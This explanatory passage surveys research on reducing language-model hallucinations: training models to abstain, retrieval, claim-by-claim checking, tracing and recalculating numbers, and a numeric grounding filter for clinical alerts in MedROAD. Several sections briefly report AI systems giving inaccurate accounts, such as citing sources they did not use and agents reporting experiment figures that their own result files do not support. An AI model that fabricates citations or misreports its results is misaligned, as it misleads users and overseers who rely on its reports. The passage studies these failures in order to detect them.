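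Reinforcement learning can also eliminate abstention. On mathematics problems, Granite abstained only 0.03% of the time before training, so there were almost no abstentions to reward, and afterwards it never abstained. Jha and colleagues partly solved this by first training it on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, wrong answers had fallen from 54% to 26%, but correct answers had also fallen, from 46% to 35%.

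Even a well-chosen penalty may not teach a model to judge each question separately. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with different penalties for wrong answers. When the penalty was below a threshold, the model still answered most of the problems where abstaining would have scored better. At four times the threshold, it abstained even on problems it had always solved before.

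*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward for each question, using several replies to estimate the model's confidence. This beat a fixed reward on only 17 of 31 datasets, but did not lower accuracy.

Training that rewards false statements can also do lasting damage. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) found that models memorized hallucinations that training had reinforced, and became less likely to choose "None of the above" on related questions. The models still recalled these hallucinations later in training, and a penalty for departing from the original model did not solve the problem.

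Chen, Jha and their colleagues used models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may respond differently. Jha and colleagues' larger model coped better with high rewards for abstaining, but a comparison of two models from different developers is weak evidence of a trend. These experiments also cannot show how far rewards explain why some leading models of late 2026 rarely guess when told to abstain if unsure, while others usually guess.

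### From recall to reading

A document can supply a fact that training a model to abstain cannot, such as Kalai's birthday. In retrieval-augmented generation, software splits a collection of documents into passages, scores each for relevance to the question, and adds the highest-scoring ones to the prompt. The model can then take the answer from those passages instead of recalling it, as it can with web search.

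The second version of MedROAD, a hospital records system, used a language model to suggest diagnoses. In *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, Boulanger (2026) reports that mandatory web checks on the model's clinical content reduced the measured hallucination rate from about 10% to about 3%. Fabricated citations fell by 85–95%, outdated information and wrong guideline details by 60–70%, and errors in drug doses by only 50–60%. The checks made replies take three to five times as long. In the much harder test by Fan and colleagues, search only halved the best model's hallucination rate, to about 30%.

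*SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems, cites a study in which legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated at rates of up to 33%. According to the survey, retrieval can fail because the passages are on the right topic but lack the answer, because they contradict each other, or because the model overlooks material in the middle of a long prompt. A system that searches repeatedly can also base its next query on an earlier false claim and carry the error forward.

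A model can also cite a real document it did not use. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes how a model may answer from memory and then add a plausible citation. Checking that the link works does not reveal this. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that the source may also be unreliable, so even an accurate citation can support a false claim.

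A model can easily misreport numbers even with the right document in the prompt. Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026) note in *VeriFin* that an answer about a company filing may use the wrong year, scale, sign or definition and still look plausible.

### Checking one claim at a time

A separate check can look for such errors after the model replies. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) checks suspect answers claim by claim against the retrieved text. It then removes an unsupported claim, replaces it with words from the source, or has a model rewrite it. Using the source's words keeps the answer close to the evidence but can make it read awkwardly.

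*MARCH* (2026) turns every important number in a reply into a question that has only that number as its answer. If the reply states that 50 people will take the bar exam in Beijing in 2025, the question has to mention both Beijing and 2025. Without the city, the answer could be a correct figure for the whole country, which would seem to contradict the reply. A model can then answer the question from the source, and a program can compare that answer with the number in the reply.

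Language models do much of this checking, and they also make mistakes. For quantities, ordinary software can do part of it instead.

### Tracing each number to its source

The simplest numerical check is to look for each number in the source, but this can miss most errors. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined research papers written by AI agents. The agents had run the experiments and saved the results in files. Human annotators labelled 211 reported results and found 53 that the files didn't support. Of these, 47 were real numbers from the files attached to the wrong thing, such as a standard deviation reported as an average. Looking for the number anywhere in the files would have accepted 50 of the 53.

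Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the results file. It tries up to ten slightly different values and certifies the reported value only if it fits better than all of them. In one paper, an agent reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a setting rather than a result, so the program did not certify it.

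| Method | Supported numbers accepted, out of 158 | Unsupported numbers accepted, out of 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for the number anywhere | 158 | 50 |
| Comparing the context as well | 78 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as judge | about 150 | 19 |

The program was cautious and left half of the supported numbers uncertified, so a team that treated "not certified" as "false" would reject many supported numbers. Combining the program with the language model gave the most reliable verdicts. Both methods accepted 52 of the 129 numbers that the researchers had not used for tuning, and 51 of those 52 were supported. Someone would still have had to check the other 77, of which 43 were supported.

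The program also skips whole numbers, because most of them are counts, years or labels. It would not check a claim that a company employs 2,100 people.

### Recalculating the number

Tracing can't confirm a correct figure that the source doesn't state, such as the invented company's 8.4% revenue growth, so a program has to calculate it. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses two language models to extract numerical statements from a scientific paper and keeps only those on which both agree. A third model rereads them, and fixed code then runs one of eleven kinds of check, such as adding up a table row and comparing the result with the printed total.

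Hall and colleagues apply the idea to answers about American company filings, which carry machine-readable tags that give each figure's meaning, period and unit. A language model proposes which facts and formula the question needs. Software then takes the values from the tags and looks for the formula in the question, the filing or a list of standard definitions. For Apple's operating expenses in 2025, it adds research costs of $34,550 million to selling and administrative costs of $27,601 million to get $62,151 million. The software accepts an answer only if the answer matches the calculated value to within half a unit of the last reported digit. If it can't establish the facts or the formula, it abstains.

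In a test on Qwen3-30B's answers to 600 questions, a language model acting as judge accepted 166 correct answers and 87 wrong ones. The recalculation accepted 304 correct answers and no wrong ones, but it also rejected 63 correct answers and abstained on two questions. Some rejections occurred because it used the wrong facts, as when it compared a correct figure for 2025 with data for 2026.

The test suited the method because the researchers built the questions from calculations declared in the filings, and the software uses those same calculations. On 403 questions from another collection, the software again accepted no wrong answers from the same model, but it rejected 73 correct ones and abstained on 82 questions. The approach also needs tagged data, which most documents don't have.

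### A filter for bedside alerts

The third version of MedROAD, which Boulanger tested on past records from heart patients in intensive care, combines these methods. It estimates a patient's risk of deteriorating, and when the risk is high, a language model writes a three-sentence alert. The prompt contains the risk score, the alert threshold and the five factors that most affected the score, along with an instruction not to speculate beyond these data. The model doesn't have to calculate anything because the prompt already includes every number it needs.

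A program then extracts the numbers from the alert and calculates

grounding score = numbers traced to the prompt / all numbers in the alert.

If the score is below 0.90, the software discards the alert and fills in a fixed template instead. One sample alert contained two numbers, a risk score of 0.843 and a threshold of 0.72. Both came from the prompt, so the alert scored 1. If the model had added an invented lactate level, only two of the three numbers would have come from the prompt, and the alert would have failed with a score of 2/3.

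The filter reliably rejects narratives with an untraceable number only when they are short, although Boulanger writes that it rejects any such narrative. A text with ten numbers, one of them invented, scores exactly 0.90 and passes. An alert with two or three numbers would fail if one were invented, but a long report could pass the same threshold with several invented figures.

The trial did not show that the filter catches invented numbers. Of 180 alerts, the system rejected seven, all wrongly. Three mentioned the "next 12 h", the period the forecast covers, but 12 was missing from the list of permitted numbers. The other four contained "white blood cell count", and a separate check for demographic descriptions flagged the word "white". Boulanger fixed both faults and concludes that the filter has no demonstrated detection rate. Planting false numbers in the alerts would measure the rate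 directly.

### The errors that pass

The table compares simple tracing with recalculation, using the invented company whose revenue rose from $380m to $412m.

| Sentence | Simple tracing | Recalculation |
|---|---|---|
| "Revenue grew 8.4%." (correct) | Rejects | Accepts |
| "Revenue grew 12%." | Rejects | Rejects |
| "Revenue grew to $380m." | Accepts | Rejects, if it picks the right year |
| "Revenue was $412." | Accepts, if it ignores units | Rejects |
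| "The company employs 2,100 people." | Rejects | Abstains |
| "Headcount was stable." | Finds no number | Finds no number |

A filter like MedROAD's therefore catches fabricated numbers and most wrong calculations, but it misses genuine numbers in the wrong place. It can also miss small rounding errors because the program allows slight differences.

The filter also passes wrong words about a correct number. In the version Boulanger tested, a software fault labelled every change in a blood test as "rising", even when troponin, a sign of heart damage, was falling. The filter compares only numbers, so it could not detect this. It also passed an error from the fixed template, which named a change in blood pressure as a main reason for a patient's high risk, although that change had lowered the risk estimate.

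An unsafe recommendation based on correct figures would get a perfect score, and so would an alert that named the wrong drug but gave no dose. The web checks in the second version of MedROAD might catch a false claim about a drug, but the third version doesn't include them.
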